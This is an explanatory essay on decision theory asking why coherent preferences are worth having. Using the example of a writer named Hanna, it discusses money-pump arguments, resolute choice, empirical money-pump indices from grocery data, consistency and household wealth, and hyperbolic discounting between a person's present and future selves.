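# Why coherent preferences are worth having: trade with one's future self and freedom from inner conflict

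## What coherent preferences are, and two reasons for wanting them

A preference is a disposition to rank one option above another. Economists, philosophers and psychologists use preferences to explain what people choose and to judge whether they choose well. To judge choices, they use rules about how one person's preferences should fit together, and preferences that obey these rules are coherent. The weakest rule in common use forbids circular rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The strongest requires that a single numerical scale could represent everything the person prefers. There are two practical reasons to want coherence. A coherent person can rely on her own later choices, and she has less inner conflict in the present. It is an open question how much of the value of coherence comes from each.

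Rankings have had this central place for about a century. Economists once mostly assumed that people pursue pleasure, and derived preferences from amounts of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure those amounts accurately, so social scientists should work with orderings alone. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to minds. Most economists did not follow him. One simple reason to distinguish preference from choice is that someone can prefer one lottery prize to another without ever getting to choose between them.

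### Ranking three evenings

Suppose Hanna wants to finish the book she is writing and also wants to spend her evenings with friends. On Friday she can write alone all evening, write for an hour and then meet one friend for a drink, or go to a long dinner with everyone she likes. She prefers the dinner to the drink, the drink to writing alone, and the dinner to writing alone.

Her ranking is complete, because for any two of the evenings she either prefers one or counts them as equally good. It is also transitive, because whenever she finds one option at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third. A utility function represents such a ranking by assigning higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to equally good ones. It could assign 3 to the dinner, 2 to the drink and 1 to the solitary evening, or 900,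 12 and 5, since only the order matters.

A ranking of a finite set of options has a utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive, a theorem covered in lecture notes such as *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. If the ranking is complete and transitive, one such function assigns each option the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. Hanna's options get 3, 2 and 1. Conversely, any ranking that has a utility function must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is.

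Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used preferences among gambles to obtain numbers that also express how much a person prefers one thing to another. If Hanna is indifferent between the drink for certain and a fifty-fifty gamble between the dinner and the solitary evening, the drink's number is halfway between the numbers for the dinner and the solitary evening. This method requires further rules about how she ranks gambles, and theorists who equate coherence with maximising expected utility mean the whole set of rules.

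Completeness is harder to meet than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman called Kay who finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. She doesn't find them equally good either, because adding a seventh day at the beach would not make her prefer the holiday. Her preferences meet the weakest standard of coherence because they don't run in a circle, but they fail the strongest because her ranking has a gap.

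### Three conditions under one name

People use the word "incoherence" for at least three conditions that Hanna could be in.

**Cyclic preferences.** Hanna's preferences would be cyclic if she ranked the three evenings differently. Say she prefers writing alone to the hour's work with a drink, because one drink is too little company to give up pages for. She prefers the hour and the drink to the dinner, because the extra company is again too little to give up the hour for. But she prefers the dinner to writing alone, because the difference is then between a full table and nobody. No utility function fits this cycle, because the number for writing alone would have to be larger than itself. Hanna need not be wavering, since she can have a firm preference between every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses stable, circular preferences of this kind, using three jobs that differ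 in pay and interest.

**Time-inconsistent preferences.** On Monday, Hanna would rather spend Friday evening writing than at dinner. At six on Friday she prefers the dinner, although her options are the same and she has learned nothing new. If a friend had announced in the meantime that she was moving abroad, the change would have been an ordinary response to news. A well-known proposed cause of such reversals is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. As a smaller reward gets close, its value can therefore rise above that of a larger, later one.

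Someone may prefer $100 today to $105 next week, and also prefer $105 in five weeks to $100 in four. She is less patient about the present than about the future, but she is inconsistent only if she takes the $100 when the four weeks are up. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that economists had tended to conflate. Preferences are stationary if they depend only on the gap between the dates and the gap between the sums. They are time invariant if they depend on distance from the present and not on the calendar date. They are time consistent if the ranking of the same dated payments does not change as time passes. Any two of these properties imply the third, so we can infer from someone's impatience about the present that she will abandon her plans only if her preferences are time invariant.

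Halevy then tested whether the distinction matters in practice. First-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between a sum at once and a slightly different sum a week later, and between the same sums four and five weeks away. Four weeks later they faced the second choice again, with the sooner payment now immediate. At least half the students were time consistent, both in the main experiment (117 students analyzed) and in a variant (59 students). Three-quarters of the consistent students had stationary preferences, as did about half of the inconsistent ones. The sums were small and the delays short, so the proportions may not carry over to books and friendships. But impatience measured on one day was a poor guide to who would later change her mind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point with the example of wine. A person's preference for wine can depend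 on how far off it is, even if she and her future self agree about whether wine on day 10 is better than none. He finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

**Inner conflict** occurs when two or more active goals or evaluations pull towards incompatible actions at the same time. At six on Friday, for example, Hanna wants to write and wants to go out to dinner, and she cannot do both. Decision theorists model part of this by distinguishing partial preferences, which rank options in one respect, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. Two partial preferences conflict whenever they rank some pair of options in opposite orders, as when Hanna prefers writing to dinner with respect to her book but dinner to writing with respect to friendship.

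By that test almost every choice involves conflict, even the choice between a cheap kettle and a handsome one, yet most such choices trouble nobody. The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "active". A goal has to be at work in the person at that moment, which the formal model doesn't represent. Some writers fill this gap by picturing preferences as small agents. In *Towards sub agent dynamics and conflict*, a preference becomes prominent in thought through something like a grab for power inside the person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds such pictures useful but warns against taking them too far, because a part of a person may lack the structure of an agent and be only a preference for A over B, with no wider aims.

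These conditions can occur separately. Hanna's total preferences over the three evenings may be complete and transitive, with dinner first, while her partial preferences still conflict, so she sits through the dinner thinking of the chapter. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that people may end deliberation and act without resolving the conflicts behind the decision.

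In the reverse case, Hanna wakes on Monday wholly devoted to the book, on Tuesday wholly devoted to her friends, and on Wednesday to the book again. She ranks Friday's options without doubt each day, but her ranking changes from one day to the next. She has no inner conflict but very little coherence over time. Shifting preferences like hers can even look like a cycle. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* describes a dieter, Dennis, who at one time prefers keeping to his diet freely over having his jaws wired shut, at a second time prefers the wiring over breaking the diet, and at a third prefers breaking the diet over keeping to it. Together the three preferences form a cycle, although he holds at most one of them at each of those times.

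Inner conflict can still lead to incoherent preferences. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no method of combining partial rankings can satisfy four plausible conditions and also guarantee a complete and transitive total ranking. A person may therefore have orderly views about each aspect of her life but no orderly way to combine them. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, also list conflicting goals among the things that can make coherence unattainable.

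### Two claims of cause and effect

The trade argument concerns Hanna's dealings with her future selves, treating her at different times as separate choosers. If Monday's Hanna and Friday's Hanna rank the same options alike, Friday's Hanna has no motive to undo what Monday's Hanna did, so less effort is wasted. Monday's Hanna can also reasonably rely on her later choices, which lets her start projects that are worthwhile only if someone continues them. Half a book is worth little to her, and if she expects to drop it by spring, she has little reason to miss a dinner for it now. Cyclic preferences create a related problem because they can expose her to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her with what she had at the start minus some money.

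According to the conflict argument, conflicting goals occupy attention, cause discomfort and make thinking worse. Hanna writes fewer pages tonight because she is thinking about the dinner, or enjoys the dinner less because she is thinking about the pages. If her goals fitted together, she would avoid these problems immediately, even if she never made another choice.

Both arguments require more than the formal definition of coherence. The trade argument also requires preferences to agree across time, because a transitive ranking on Monday does not guarantee the same ranking on Friday. Hanna can have a total ranking that puts dinner first and still fret about her chapter, so a total ranking may not remove inner conflict. The conflict argument therefore also requires some harmony among the goals themselves, or at least that the losing goal stops troubling her once she has decided. Someone could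 pursue one of these kinds of coherence and neglect the other.

Both arguments also treat coherence as a means to an end, so they can be tested against evidence. Arkes and colleagues see little evidence that breaking rules of coherence harms people much, or that people fail to learn when it does. They accept that coherence is useful when it serves another goal. The strength of both arguments therefore depends largely on how often it does so in ordinary life.

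Whether coherence is valuable *mainly* for one of the two reasons depends on how much value would remain without each benefit. Suppose coherence is worth 10 to Hanna on an invented scale. Without the benefit of trade with her future selves, it would be worth 3, and without only the relief from conflict, it would be worth 8. Coherence is then valuable to her mainly because of the trade. But the two benefits may be harder to separate, because one may depend on the other. If Hanna trusts herself to write on Saturday, Friday's dinner may stop feeling like a betrayal of the book, so part of her relief from conflict comes from that trust. Removing either benefit might then leave only 2, and neither would be the main reason.

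The answer may also vary from person to person. In its discussion of choice over time, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside someone so fragmented by personal change that she has no lasting concerns. Inconsistent choices may be inevitable for her, and the trade argument gives her little reason to want coherence, since she has no lasting projects for later selves to protect. She could still want freedom from inner conflict, because wanting two incompatible things at once could make her miserable.

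### A taste for consistency, and plain contradiction

Some people want coherent preferences simply because they like their values to be consistent. Carlsmith considers this reason in an essay about why people who believe in no objective moral truth should still reason systematically about ethics. He quotes Nate Soares, who writes that he is built to care about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself. Carlsmith does not deny that someone can have this preference. But if consistency is one value among many, it has to compete with the rest, and a fondness for structure strikes him as "too dry and thin" to outweigh concerns such as suffering, death or joy. The preference also could not explain why philosophers treat consistency as a fixed requirement that no amount of some other good can outweigh.

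One reply is to accept the lower status and say that consistency matters to each person as much as they happen to care about it. For someone like Soares, consistency would then still have some value even without the two practical benefits. But this reply gives no reason to want consistency to anyone who doesn't already care about it. Caring about consistency for itself is also different from wanting relief from distress. If Hanna is distressed when she notices that her goals clash, relief from that distress belongs to the argument about inner conflict.

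The other answer is that inconsistency is impossible, so nobody has a choice about avoiding it. Carlsmith's example is a person who has decided to buy a suit and has also decided not to buy it. This policy is impossible rather than harmful, because she will either buy the suit or not. Likewise, someone who resolves to give everyone equal consideration and also to be especially helpful to her friends can't do both, even if she doesn't care about consistency.

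This is correct, but it covers less than it may seem to. Preferring A to B while also not preferring A to B is a contradiction, but preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is not. A person can live with such circular preferences, with a ranking that flips every Friday, or with two goals that always conflict. Logic allows all of these, so any argument against them has to show what a person loses by having them.

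## How inconsistent preferences lose value through a series of trades

Critics of circular preferences usually point to the money that someone with such preferences could lose to a money pump. The philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues published an early example in 1955, and the money pump has since become the standard argument against circular preferences.

### Three trades and a dollar

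Hanna's ranking of Friday evenings is circular. She prefers writing alone (A) to an hour's work followed by a drink (B), B to a long dinner (C), and C to A. Each preference is strong enough that she would pay a dollar to swap the option she likes less for the one she likes more. Suppose a trader controls how she spends Friday, and she starts with A.

1. The trader offers her C in exchange for A. She prefers C, so she accepts.
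2. He offers her B in exchange for C. She prefers B, so she accepts.
3. He offers her A in exchange for B and a dollar. She prefers A even at that price, so she accepts.

Hanna now has the evening she started with and one dollar less. If her preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts. The professor ends up with his first contract and $60 less.

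Hanna loses her dollar because she treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the final one, which is called backward induction. She knows she would pay the dollar in the final trade, so accepting B in the middle trade would leave her with A minus a dollar. She prefers C to that, so she would refuse B and keep C. Since she also prefers C to A, she accepts C in the first trade, keeps it and pays nothing.

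The simple pump therefore works only on someone who doesn't foresee the series of trades. Gustafsson thinks this makes it a poor argument, since anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do, even if their preferences are coherent.

### A pump that works against foresight

In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that works on people who look ahead. The trader makes the same offers, but he repeats any that Hanna refuses, up to a total of three offers. She will accept the last offer, because it will always be something she prefers to what she has. Suppose she takes C at the start. If she then accepts B, she can expect to finish with A minus a dollar. If she refuses B, she can expect to accept it when he offers it again, and to finish with B. She prefers A minus a dollar to B, so she will accept B the first time. If she instead refuses C at the start, she can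 expect to take it when he repeats the offer, and then to finish with B. Her first choice is therefore between A minus a dollar and B, so she takes C, knowing that she will end up with A and one dollar less.

The weak point in this reasoning is Hanna's prediction of what she would do after refusing the first offer. By the same reasoning, refusing would be a mistake, and someone who has made one mistake may expect to make another. If she expects to choose badly after refusing, she can no longer predict that she would end up with B, which was the reason for accepting the first trade.

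In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) remove this weakness by putting the payment first. Hanna again starts with A and knows every offer in advance. The offers end once she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she expects | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a dollar and keep A | A minus a dollar | B | To pay |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C | To swap |
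| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | To swap |

The reasoning in the table runs from the bottom up. If only the third offer remained, Hanna would take C, because she prefers it to A. At the second offer, she would therefore choose B now over C later. At the first offer, she is choosing between A minus a dollar and B, and she pays the dollar. She could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

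Every choice that foresight recommends here ends the sequence, so Hanna never has to trust herself after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. She would then reach the second offer still trusting herself. Refusing again would be irrational, because she would expect to end up with C and she prefers B, so she would take B. But she prefers A minus a dollar to B, and she could have had it by accepting the first offer. Refusing the first offer is therefore not rational.

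Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend the pump to a million dollars. It works on anyone whose preferences never reverse over a difference of one cent. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first offer, which is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. Hanna prefers each offer to the one after it, because the extra cent isn't enough to reverse her preference. By the same backward reasoning, she pays the million. In practice, she would have to believe that the trader was ready to make another hundred million offers, which would take more than three years at one a second. Her preferences among the three evenings would also have to stay the same even if the evening cost her everything she owned.

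Gustafsson would not count this as an objection. He holds that rational preferences must not force a person into irrational choices in any possible situation, so it makes no difference how likely she is to meet such a trader. He says he is not trying to show that orderly preferences are useful, or that circular ones are likely to do harm. But the likelihood matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what coherence is worth in practice.

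### Keeping to a plan

Hanna can also avoid the loss by deciding, before the first offer, to refuse all three and then doing so. This is resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan even when one would now prefer to abandon it. At the end, she has to turn down the dinner even though she prefers it to the solitary evening, the only other option left. In return, she keeps A and her dollar.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how this could work and rejects them all. His objections depend on what Hanna wants when the trader offers her the dinner. If she still prefers the dinner, all things considered, refusing it goes against her own preference, which he regards as irrational. She might reply that without the plan she would have paid the dollar. He answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. By the third offer her dollar is safe whatever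 she does, and the plan only keeps her from the dinner she prefers.

Perhaps making the plan has changed what she wants, so that she now prefers writing alone to everything else. She then escapes the pump, but only by giving up her circular preferences, as their critics recommended. Or perhaps the plan makes her unable to accept the dinner. Gustafsson finds this hard to believe, since people who keep a plan could still have abandoned it. Being able to bind herself would also add an option that the original problem does not include. If binding herself had serious enough drawbacks, she would not choose it.

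The remaining possibility is that Hanna cares about keeping her plans. She might prefer the dinner to writing alone, but prefer writing alone as planned to a dinner that breaks the plan. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for making it have gone. He also thinks it irrational to turn down a good trade only because it would complete a money pump, since a chance that has already passed is a sunk cost. He needs some restriction like this because, if any difference in how an outcome came about could make it a different outcome, no series of choices would count as inconsistent. Carlsmith notes the same difficulty, that any sequence of trades maximises some consistent utility function over whole histories of the world.

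Carlsmith nevertheless rejects the case against resolute choice. He imagines talking with someone who accepts having circular preferences. When this person foresees a money pump, he picks the option he would choose if all three were available at once, and sticks to it. Carlsmith takes Gustafsson's main objection to be that keeping a commitment is irrational when it conflicts with one's later preferences, and he doesn't believe this.

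The two disagree about whether a choice should be judged only by the options still open. Gustafsson assumes that it should, and if so, the dollar Hanna saved earlier can't justify refusing the dinner now. Someone who judges a whole course of action can count the dollar. The pump can't settle this disagreement, because only people who choose in Gustafsson's way lose money to it. In practice, it matters more to Hanna whether she can keep the plan. If she can, she can rely on her later self, which is one of the benefits of coherent preferences according to the trade argument, even though her preferences are still inconsistent.

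Her plan does have to cover the offers she will meet. Carlsmith raises the case of someone who doesn't know what options are coming, and who might choose chocolate over vanilla, then learn that strawberry is also available and pay to switch to vanilla. Trading in a circle can be reasonable when someone learns more about what she is trading. She may swap a circus ticket for an opera ticket, then pay to swap back after hearing that the opera's star is ill. Someone who hears that strawberry is available learns nothing about the quality of chocolate or vanilla, so the switch is harder to defend. The person in Carlsmith's dialogue roughly estimates what he might lose in this way and decides that he can accept it.

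### Gaps in a ranking

Kay, who could not rank the beach holiday against the painting course, has a gap in her preferences instead of a cycle. She prefers seven days at the beach to six, but she can't rank the seven-day holiday against the course either.

Suppose Kay has booked the seven-day holiday. A trader offers to swap it for the painting course, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer the holiday. He then offers her a six-day holiday for the course, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she ends up with six days when she could have kept seven. This outcome is dominated, meaning it is worse than another available outcome in one respect and better in none.

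But Kay's preferences don't require her to make either trade. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and thinks it is a poor way to exploit anyone. Kay might keep the painting course, in which case the trader would have swapped one holiday for another and earned nothing.

Kay can also rule out the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the seven-day holiday, she may keep the course but not take the six-day holiday. This rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she looks ahead.

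To see why, suppose the rule forbids her to take Y, because Y is worse than an option X that she turned down, but allows her to take Z. If she preferred Y to Z, then Z would be worse than Y and therefore worse than X, so the rule would forbid Z too. So she never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one. The only remaining risk is that every option left is forbidden, and she avoids this by turning an option down only when something at least as acceptable will be available later.

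Hanna could follow the same rule. After refusing to pay a dollar for A, she could not take B, and after refusing B, she could not take C. She would keep A and her money, but she would have to refuse C even though she prefers it to A. The proof that Kay avoids such a sacrifice assumes transitive preferences, which Hanna does not have.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy of following a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He accepts that if rationality required this, his argument that every ranking must be complete would fail. But he sees no reason to think it does. Once the seven-day holiday is gone, Kay has no preference between the course and six days at the beach, so he finds nothing irrational in her taking the six days.

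That may be right, but Kay doesn't need the rule to be compulsory. She only needs to be allowed to follow it and to lose nothing by doing so. The threat of losing money through trades therefore gives her little reason to fill the gap in her ranking. This limits how much coherence the trade argument can support. Someone whose preferences contain gaps can protect herself from dominated outcomes with a good memory and some foresight, even though no single utility function can represent her preferences.

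### Whether the lost dollar is a loss

A more basic doubt about the pump would apply even if Hanna could neither look ahead nor keep a plan. An event is a loss only by some standard. Hanna started with A and ended with A minus a dollar, which is a loss by her preference for the first over the second. But she got there through three trades, each of which she regarded as an improvement. It is not obvious why we should judge the result by that one preference rather than by the three she acted on.

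The doubt is stronger in an example with apples. Suppose a man is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. He will swap two dollars for an apple and then the apple for one dollar, which leaves him a dollar down although he minded neither swap. The reverse swaps would leave him a dollar up. Together, his attitudes seem to make one dollar as good as two. They also seem to make four apples as good as two, because he would swap four apples for four dollars and four dollars for two apples. If a loaf of bread is worth two dollars to him, it is worth both one apple and two. Someone who values everything equally has no reason to regret losing a dollar, and no more reason to make his preferences coherent than to make them less so.

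This conclusion follows only if his indifference between two dollars and an apple, and between an apple and one dollar, makes him indifferent between two dollars and one. But a person with incoherent preferences may well not be consistent in this way. A direct test is to offer him a choice between one dollar and two. If he takes the two dollars, he prefers two dollars to one, and by that preference the swaps made him worse off. If he doesn't mind which he gets, he has lost nothing, but he also hasn't been money-pumped, because a money pump requires a payment that the victim would rather not make.

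Hanna's case is clearer, because money plays no part in her cycle. Her preferences among the evenings conflict, but whichever evening she has, she would rather have it with an extra dollar. She could also spend the dollar on something unrelated to Friday. So she does lose something by her own standard.

The objection is more successful against the idea that she can learn from the loss what to change. If she avoids the pump by staying with A, she goes against her preference for C over A. If she stops at C, she goes against her preference for B over C, and if she stops at B, against her preference for A over B. Carlsmith asks why she should change any of these preferences if each matters more to her than a dollar. He adds that we can't answer by promising her more utility, because she doesn't have a utility function yet, and the question is whether she should acquire one.

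Fixing the cycle means giving up a preference, which can also be painful. Hanna can reasonably keep her cyclic preferences if they cost her a dollar once in her life, but less reasonably if they cost her a dollar a day.

### What a trader could take from real shoppers

Carlsmith suspects the loss is usually small. He thinks people rarely meet strict money pumps in real life, and that someone who wants more money or influence might do better to practise public speaking or go for a jog. Economists have tried to measure people's exposure to money pumps by looking for cycles in what they buy.

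Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, used checkout records from four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest, covering the food purchases of 494 households from June 1991 to June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods to reduce the effect of stocking up. They inferred that a household preferred the basket it bought to any other it could have afforded, and these inferred preferences sometimes ran in a circle.

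*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader 2026) gives a small example of how a trader could profit from such circular preferences. On one trip a shopper pays $11 for a first basket when a second basket would have cost $8. On another trip she pays $9 for the second basket when the first would have cost $7. On each trip she seems to prefer the basket she buys, so her two choices contradict each other. A trader could buy each basket at the prices of the trip on which she didn't choose it, for $7 and $8, and sell both to her for the $20 she paid. His $5 profit would be 25 percent of her spending on the two trips, and this percentage is the money pump index.

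Echenique and colleagues found at least one such contradiction in the purchases of 396 of the 494 households. The index was usually small, averaging about 6 percent, or about $12.80 of the average household's $213 in monthly food spending. Only a few households had a typical index above 10 percent.

No household lost this money. The trader is a fiction the economists use to measure inconsistency, and a real trader would have to know each household's choices and hold its groceries until prices changed. The index is also an average over separate cycles, so it does not give the total a trader could extract. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes a measure of that total and connects it in the long run to the utility a consumer wastes. This utility is quasilinear, meaning each extra dollar adds the same amount of it. It supplies the standard that was missing according to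 the objection about apples, but only for people whose good the economist is willing to measure in dollars.

Even the 6 percent may contain little real inconsistency. The records gave shelf prices, but 14 percent of transactions took place at some other price, mainly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues therefore tested whether errors in the recorded prices could make consistent households look inconsistent. They estimated the size of these errors from the observed variation in coupon discounts, and found that every contradiction was small enough for such errors to explain. The test's design favours that result, but even when they cut the assumed error to a fifth of its size, only about 5 percent of the contradictions were too large to explain.

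The method also cannot distinguish a cycle from a change of mind. The purchases took place at different times, so a household's preferences may have changed between them, like those of the Hanna who wants only her book on Monday and only her friends on Tuesday. Echenique and colleagues tested for seasonal changes in taste by comparing ice cream with all other food. If tastes shifted with the seasons, contradictions between summer and winter should have been more severe than others. But the average index was 1.52 percent between summer and winter, lower than the 2.16 percent between winter and spring. This is evidence against a seasonal change in taste, but it doesn't rule out changes that don't follow a calendar.

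The number of contradictions alone reveals little. When the economists simulated 494 households that divided the same budgets among goods at random, only three or four on average contradicted themselves, compared with 396 of the real households. By this count, random shopping looks more rational than real shopping. Echenique and colleagues concluded that random behaviour is a poor benchmark for irrationality because it can come very close to rational behaviour.

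The size of the inconsistency also depends on the measure. The economist Sydney Afriat's older efficiency index measures how much of a household's spending one would have to disregard to remove its contradictions. For the same purchases, the figure was only about 2 percent. Afriat's index breaks each cycle at its weakest link, while the money pump index adds up the gains from every link.

Echenique and colleagues examined only cycles of two, three or four purchases, because 26 periods allow more than 10²⁵ cycles. Longer cycles might have had larger losses. Kader tested this by repeatedly shuffling the periods, taking a manageable set of cycles from each order, and weighting them so that short cycles would not count too heavily. The average index across the 396 households was 6.07 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for the short cycles alone. A quarter of these households had an average below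 about 3.5 percent, a quarter had one above about 8 percent, and the highest average was 27.8 percent. The worst single cycle in any household was 40 percent.

These figures fit the view of Arkes and colleagues that incoherence does people little demonstrable harm. But the figures come from one set of shoppers in the early 1990s, buying food that most of them bought regularly. People might lose more through incoherence in larger and rarer decisions, such as buying a house, which grocery records don't cover.

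### Consistency and household wealth

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested how consistently members of the CentERpanel, a Dutch survey panel, chose in an experiment, and compared the results with their households' wealth. According to a blog post on an early version, *Who is rational?* (2011), the sample was 1,182 households.

Choi and colleagues gave each participant 25 rounds of the same task. In each round, a computer drew a line showing the possible ways to divide tokens between a blue and a red account. The slope of the line set how many tokens in one account the participant had to give up to get one more in the other, and both the slope and the budget varied from round to round. As with the groceries, the economists could check whether a single utility function would explain all of a person's choices, and measure how far the choices were from fitting one.

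People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. Better-off and better-educated people were more consistent, as were men and the young. The grocery data show a partly similar pattern, with more severe contradictions in poorer, older and less educated households. But these differences do not account for the link with wealth, because Choi and colleagues had already controlled for current income, education and family structure, and the estimate changed little when they added past income, risk tolerance and personality test results.

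The 15 to 19 percent difference in wealth doesn't show how much inconsistency costs people, because the experiment varied the budget lines at random but did not make some people more consistent and then follow their savings. Someone who pays close attention to tokens on a screen may also pay close attention to her pension, and that attention could explain both her high score and her wealth. People with more money may also have more practice at dividing it between risky investments, which could raise their scores. Statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers have measured, and they remove them incompletely when the measurements are poor.

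If consistency does make people richer, money pumps are an unlikely reason. Even a trader who captured the full 6 percent on every grocery bill would take only a small part of most household budgets, and no such trader exists. A more plausible explanation is that consistent people make better decisions about saving, borrowing and investing. Choi and colleagues treat consistency as a criterion of decision quality. If it is a sign of good decision-making rather than the cause, a person who repaired one cycle in her preferences would have no reason to expect 15 percent more wealth.

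Consistency is also an imperfect sign of good decisions. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) examines experiments in which people divide money between two equally likely outcomes. Putting more money on the more expensive outcome is wasteful, because swapping the two amounts gives the same chances of the same payoffs and costs less. Some people who passed the usual consistency test still chose wastefully, as Choi and colleagues had first noticed.

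A person might put every token in the blue account because she likes blue. Her choices are perfectly consistent, since she always maximises the number of blue tokens. But in a round where she could have 50 blue tokens or 100 red ones, and each account is equally likely to pay, choosing blue halves her expected winnings. This happens even though her preferences contain no cycle that a money pump could exploit.

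## How a person bargains with their future selves

Hanna will probably never meet a trader who can exploit her circular preferences, but she deals with her future selves every day. On Monday she outlines a chapter so that she can write quickly on Saturday. On Thursday she goes to bed early so that she can think on Friday. Each time, one self gives something up and a later self benefits. Some economists and philosophers describe this as a bargain between selves.

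### What each self gives and gets

The earlier self can save money, prepare work or abstain from something, and the later self uses the result as the earlier one intended. For example, she spends the savings on the months of unpaid leave they were meant for, or writes the chapter the earlier self outlined instead of starting a different one.

Nothing Hanna does on Saturday can affect Monday, so her earlier self gets only an expectation from the exchange. That expectation can be very valuable, because if she trusts herself to write on Saturday, she can take Monday evening off.

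An online essay, *On Defecting On Yourself*, compares this with David Ricardo's theory of trade between countries. Two countries can both gain from trade if each makes the goods it gives up least to produce, even if one is better at making everything. If Hanna works when she is tired, she gives up an hour of easy sleep for an hour that produces little. If she stays in bed when she is alert, she gives up an hour of good writing. She gets more of both if she sleeps when tired and leaves the work for later. The author reports getting more done this way than by working past the planned finishing time, though that is one person's experience.

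Hanna's tired and alert selves may want to write the same book and differ only in what they are good at. But if she doubts that she will work when she is alert, she'll stay up tonight and write badly.

### Agreement and predictability

Coherent preferences could help with such dealings in two ways. If Hanna's selves want the same things, they have nothing to bargain over. The philosopher Natalie Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone crossing a two-lane street, whose first self walks to the middle because she knows her second self will want to reach the far side. If Hanna's selves want different things but she can predict what each will do, she can at least plan around the disagreement.

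Both benefits can be measured with an example that Gold takes from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. Someone goes to the cinema every Saturday and must miss one of the next four films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order. But each Saturday she gives the current evening twice the weight of any other.

| Her selves | When she writes the report | Value of the film she misses |
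|---|---|---|
| Agree, because they weigh all evenings equally | Week 1 | 3 |
| Disagree, and she foresees it | Week 2 | 5 |
| Disagree, and she doesn't foresee it | Week 4 | 13 |

Without foresight, she compares missing the first film, which now counts as 6, with missing next week's film, which counts as 5. She goes out and plans to write the report next week. In week 2 she compares 10 with 8, and in week 3 she compares 16 with 13, so she keeps going out until she has to miss the best film. With foresight, she knows in week 2 that she would also go out in week 3, so she chooses between missing tonight's film (10) and missing the last one (13), and she writes the report. In week 1 she can rely on herself to write it in week 2, so she sees the first film.

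Prediction alone reduces her loss from 13 to 5, and agreement between her selves would reduce it by another 2. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a person can get much of the benefit of dealing with her future selves mainly by knowing their preferences, even if she doesn't share them.

### Dinner tonight or pages on Sunday

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, starts from hyperbolic discounting, which makes a person's preferences disagree over time in a predictable way. In a simple version, the present value of a reward is its amount divided by one plus the delay in days.

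Suppose Friday's dinner is worth 50 to Hanna when it happens. If she stays in to write instead, she gets 120 on Sunday, when she reads the finished pages. She discounts each reward by dividing its value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. As she sits down to dinner, the dinner is worth 50/1 = 50 and the pages are worth 120/3 = 40, so she prefers the dinner. A week earlier, the dinner was worth 50/8 = 6.25 and the pages 120/10 = 12, so she preferred to write. Her preference switches about ten hours before the dinner, which is a little before ten in the morning if dinner starts at eight in the evening.

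This rate of discounting is unrealistically steep, since it halves the value of a reward after one day. Researchers usually multiply the delay by a number that differs from person to person. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) uses 0.003 in an example. Someone with this rate would prefer $450 now to $900 in a year, because the $900 is worth only about $430 to her today. The steeper rate produces the same pattern and makes the sums easier to follow.

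Now suppose Hanna faces the same choice on four Fridays in a row and must decide tonight for all of them. The present values add up to the following totals.

| Friday | Dinner | Writing | Advantage of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Next week | 6.25 | 12 | 5.75 |
| In two weeks | 3.33 | 7.06 | 3.73 |
| In three weeks | 2.27 | 5 | 2.73 |
| Total | 61.9 | 64.1 | 2.2 |

She now prefers to write, although tonight's dinner is as tempting as before. Four Fridays are just enough to change her preference. With three, she would still prefer the dinners, by 59.6 to 59.1.

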